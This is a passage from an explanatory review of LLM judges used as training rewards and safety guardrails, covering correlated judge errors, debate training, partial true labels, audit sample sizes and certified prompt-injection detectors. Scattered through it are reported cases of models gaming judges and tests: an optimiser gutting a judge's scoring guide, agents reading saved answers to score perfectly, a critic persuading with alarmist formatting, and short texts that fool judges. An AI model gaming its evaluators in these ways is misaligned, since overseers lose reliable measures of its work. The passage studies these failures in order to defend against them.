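A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of *n* judges has an error with variance *V*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If *m* judges made independent errors, the variance would be *V*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

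$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, *m* is 9/4.52, or 1.99. With a hundred judges and the same correlation, *m* would be 2.24, and it could not exceed 1/0.44, or 2.27, however many judges were added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine judge models from seven companies. The main experiment used MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the average correlation was 0.44.

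| | MNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Best single judge** | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| **Majority vote of all nine** | 72.0% | 92.7% |
| **Predicted for nine independent judges** | 94.0% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step on MNLI raised the average correlation to 0.456. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they could use the true labels to set the weights.

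Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

MNLI may make panels look worse than they are, because many of its items are ambiguous enough that people disagree too. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli's tasks differ from safety judging, so the correlation among safety judges may be higher or lower. Gupta and Joshi also cite a method that models what judges have in common. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody had tested it in reinforcement learning.

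### Training with a critic

In debate training, a second model tries to expose mistakes the judge would otherwise miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes Google DeepMind experiments on competition mathematics. Each round had three steps.

1. One model, called Alice, proposes a solution.
2. A second model, Bob, argues that the solution is wrong.
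3. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether Alice is right. This verdict is the training reward.

The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. After training, they kept only Alice's first answer from the debate.

Training Alice without Bob kept raising the judge's reward, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. This closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without Bob and the peak from training on true answers. If those two peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%. Comparing peaks understates one advantage of debate, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training Alice alone and might end up well below the peak.

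Bob exploited the judge too. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a "catastrophic" error. In early experiments, this made accuracy collapse. The researchers prevented the collapse by limiting the length of Bob's visible critique, but not its private reasoning. They acknowledge that the limit may also cut off valid criticism.

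Debate shows that a loop can improve without true labels, but the method suits mistakes that the judge can recognise once someone points them out. If a chatbot omits a drug warning for patients with impaired kidneys, Bob could point out the omission to the judge. If neither Bob nor the judge knows that the drug harms such patients, the debate won't reveal it. Debate might also make a safeguard too strict, because Bob argues against every answer. He could claim that a good answer about sedation would help a poisoner, and a judge swayed by alarming language might reject it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested only mathematics, so this is an inference.

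A more direct remedy is to train the judge to reject tricks that have already fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this cut the average number of wrong approvals per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But this training may leave the judge open to new tricks. A new search found other short texts that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

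### True labels for a fifth of the problems

The dispute over outside checks is clearest in majority-vote training, where a model's most common answer is treated as correct. One remedy that uses no outside check is to keep the labels from changing during training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) generated labels in advance from the original model's majority answers and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with continually updated labels, and the results were comparable. Keeping the labels constant stops mistakes from compounding but doesn't correct them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilising methods without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a majority that is systematically wrong.

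Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked how much a limited number of true labels could help. They bought labels for 20% of the problems and used majority answers for the rest. To find the most useful problems to label, they compared the advantages that the responses would get from the true label with those from the majority answer:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

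Here *A*ᵢ is response *i*'s advantage under the true label, and *Ã*ᵢ is its advantage under the majority answer. In one example, three of eight responses to a problem share the same wrong answer.

| Other five responses | Gap | Effect of buying the true label |
|---|---|---|
| **One correct, four with different wrong answers** | 4.55 | Rewards the correct response and stops rewarding the three |
| **All wrong, each different** | 2.83 | Stops rewarding the three, but finds nothing to reward |
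| **All with the same wrong answer as the three** | 0 | None, because every response gets the same reward either way |

In experiments with three Qwen3 models on mathematics, choosing the problems with the largest gaps gave the best results. Training still collapsed when the researchers chose problems at random. But computing the gap requires the true label, so a developer can't use it to decide which labels to buy.

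Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore built a practical version, called CARE. One small classifier predicts which majority answers are reliable, and another predicts the gap for the others. CARE obtains labels where the predicted gap is largest, and the classifiers keep learning from those labels. It trains on the majority answers that look reliable and discards the remaining problems. With labels for 20% of the problems, CARE consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with true labels throughout. Some of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful problems, since in a separate test, removing all the wrong majority labels was enough to stabilise training.

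Other outside checks have worked despite having little or imperfect information. Gupta and Joshi report that checking majority answers with formal proofs gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for true labels. In another experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool approved were correct. Weighting the votes by the tool's verdicts still improved training in all 15 comparisons, but discarding answers based on those verdicts made training worse.

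These results support using an outside check and suggest that choosing the right cases to check matters more than checking many. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, a perfect judge alternating with the original one had to check every second step to prevent the worst collapse.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for safeguards, because it also describes a chatbot that always refuses the doctor's question. A true label won't stop the refusals, so the developer would have to fine-tune the chatbot on an example of a good answer, perhaps one written by a doctor.

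### How many checks an audit needs

Developers can also use true labels to measure a judge's error rate. Suppose an expert checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* checks without a mistake give a limit of roughly 3/*n*. If the expert finds one mistake in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

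This limit applies to the average over all traffic. If sedation makes up 5% of requests, only about 15 of the 300 checks will be about it, and 15 checks without a mistake show only that the error rate on sedation is below 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks on the topic, or 6,000 random checks. Wrong approvals need even more checks because they can occur only on bad responses. The table assumes that 2% of responses on every topic are bad.

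| Error rate to keep below 1% | Share of traffic that counts | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| **All mistakes** | 100% | 300 |
| **All mistakes on one topic** | 5% | 6,000 |
| **Wrong approvals** | 2% | 15,000 |
| **Wrong approvals on one topic** | 0.1% | 300,000 |

A developer who can pick out the sedation questions needs only 300 checks, but first has to suspect that the judge handles those questions badly. The expert's labels also have to be right, which is hard to establish where people dispute the rules.

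An audit before training can't rule out exploitable mistakes, because the policy may not yet produce the responses that trigger them, so the developer has to repeat the audit on the policy's current responses. If ten separate audits each have a 5% chance of setting the upper limit on the judge's mistake rate too low, the chance of at least one such error can reach 40%. Keeping the total risk at 5% takes about 530 checks per audit, with no mistakes found.

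### Certified limits for guardrails

Jawad and colleagues use similar arithmetic to enforce their cap on the share of attacks that get past a judge. In the simpler of their two methods, a language model writes 20 versions of the judge's instructions. The judge tries each version on labelled attacks that weren't used to write it, and the method calculates an upper limit on the share of future attacks the judge would miss with that version. Among the versions whose limit is within the cap, the method picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

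Testing many versions makes it more likely that one looks safe by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. Jawad and colleagues allow a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, which leaves 0.5% for each of the 20 versions. To be certified as missing at most 10% of attacks, a version would have to catch all of about 50 test attacks. For a limit of 1%, it would have to catch all of about 530.

In 4 of 12 settings for detecting prompt injection (instructions an attacker slips into a model's input), none of the 20 versions passed. The second method uses the results to write better versions, while limiting the information about the test data that reaches the search so that it can't overfit. It found a version that passed in all 12 settings. On one dataset, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, lowering the cap from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless requests that got through from 89% to 78%. Every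 certified version stayed within its cap on new test data.

The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It can fail if attackers change their methods, the users change or the developer replaces the judge model. It also doesn't cover attackers who keep trying until something works. In a test, the version with a 10% cap missed at most 7% of attacks even when the attacker had 100 tries, but that result isn't part of the guarantee.

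Such a limit suits a finished guardrail better than a judge that supplies training rewards, because training is meant to change the responses the judge sees. The limit also applies to the average across attacks, so a judge could miss every attack of one rare kind and still stay below 10%.

### Making the judge an adviser

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a judge's verdicts should be advisory and that mechanical checks should determine the outcome. Wahi bases this on months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The systems reviewed contracts, legal compliance and code.

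In an early prototype, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded the default of 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's usual scores. The judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system chose the broken version as the best.

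In Wahi's later design, a change must pass fixed checks before a judge model sees it. For example, the software must still be able to read the output, and the new instructions must not tell the model to open files. The judge can reject a change that passes these checks but can't approve one that fails. After an approved change, the system reruns its tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. Over about fifty rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes.

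Wahi also recommends adding a test case that no honest system can pass. In one early set of runs, agents scored 47 out of 47 by reading saved answers, while the same system scored 68% without access to the files. One of the 47 cases accidentally had an absurd reference answer, so the perfect score revealed the cheating.

The evidence comes from one engineer's report, which had no comparison run in which the judge had the final say. The checks also depend on judges more than the argument implies. Six of the 13 interventions followed a fall in the pass rate, and for much of the work a language model helped decide whether a case had passed. Outside labels can be wrong too. When a software fault reversed some human labels, the optimising model deleted correct tax rules to match them.

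The main objection for safeguards is that safety often can't be checked mechanically. A program can test whether an agent opened a forbidden file, whether a hotline number matches the user's country, or whether a judge's input contains reasoning it shouldn't see. It can also compare a dose with a published maximum if the reply states the dose clearly. But it can't determine whether an answer about sedation is careful enough, or whether a request for fiction hides a request for instructions. Wahi acknowledges this problem and lists several of the judge's biases as having no mechanical solution, including its tendency to treat trivial faults as more serious than important ones.

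A rule that only roughly tracks safety can also do harm if it overrides a better judge. No argument could get around a ban on replies that mention both fentanyl and an infusion rate, but the ban would block every useful answer to the doctor. For questions like this, a person with the relevant knowledge has to have the final say over the judge, and that person can check only a small share of the verdicts.
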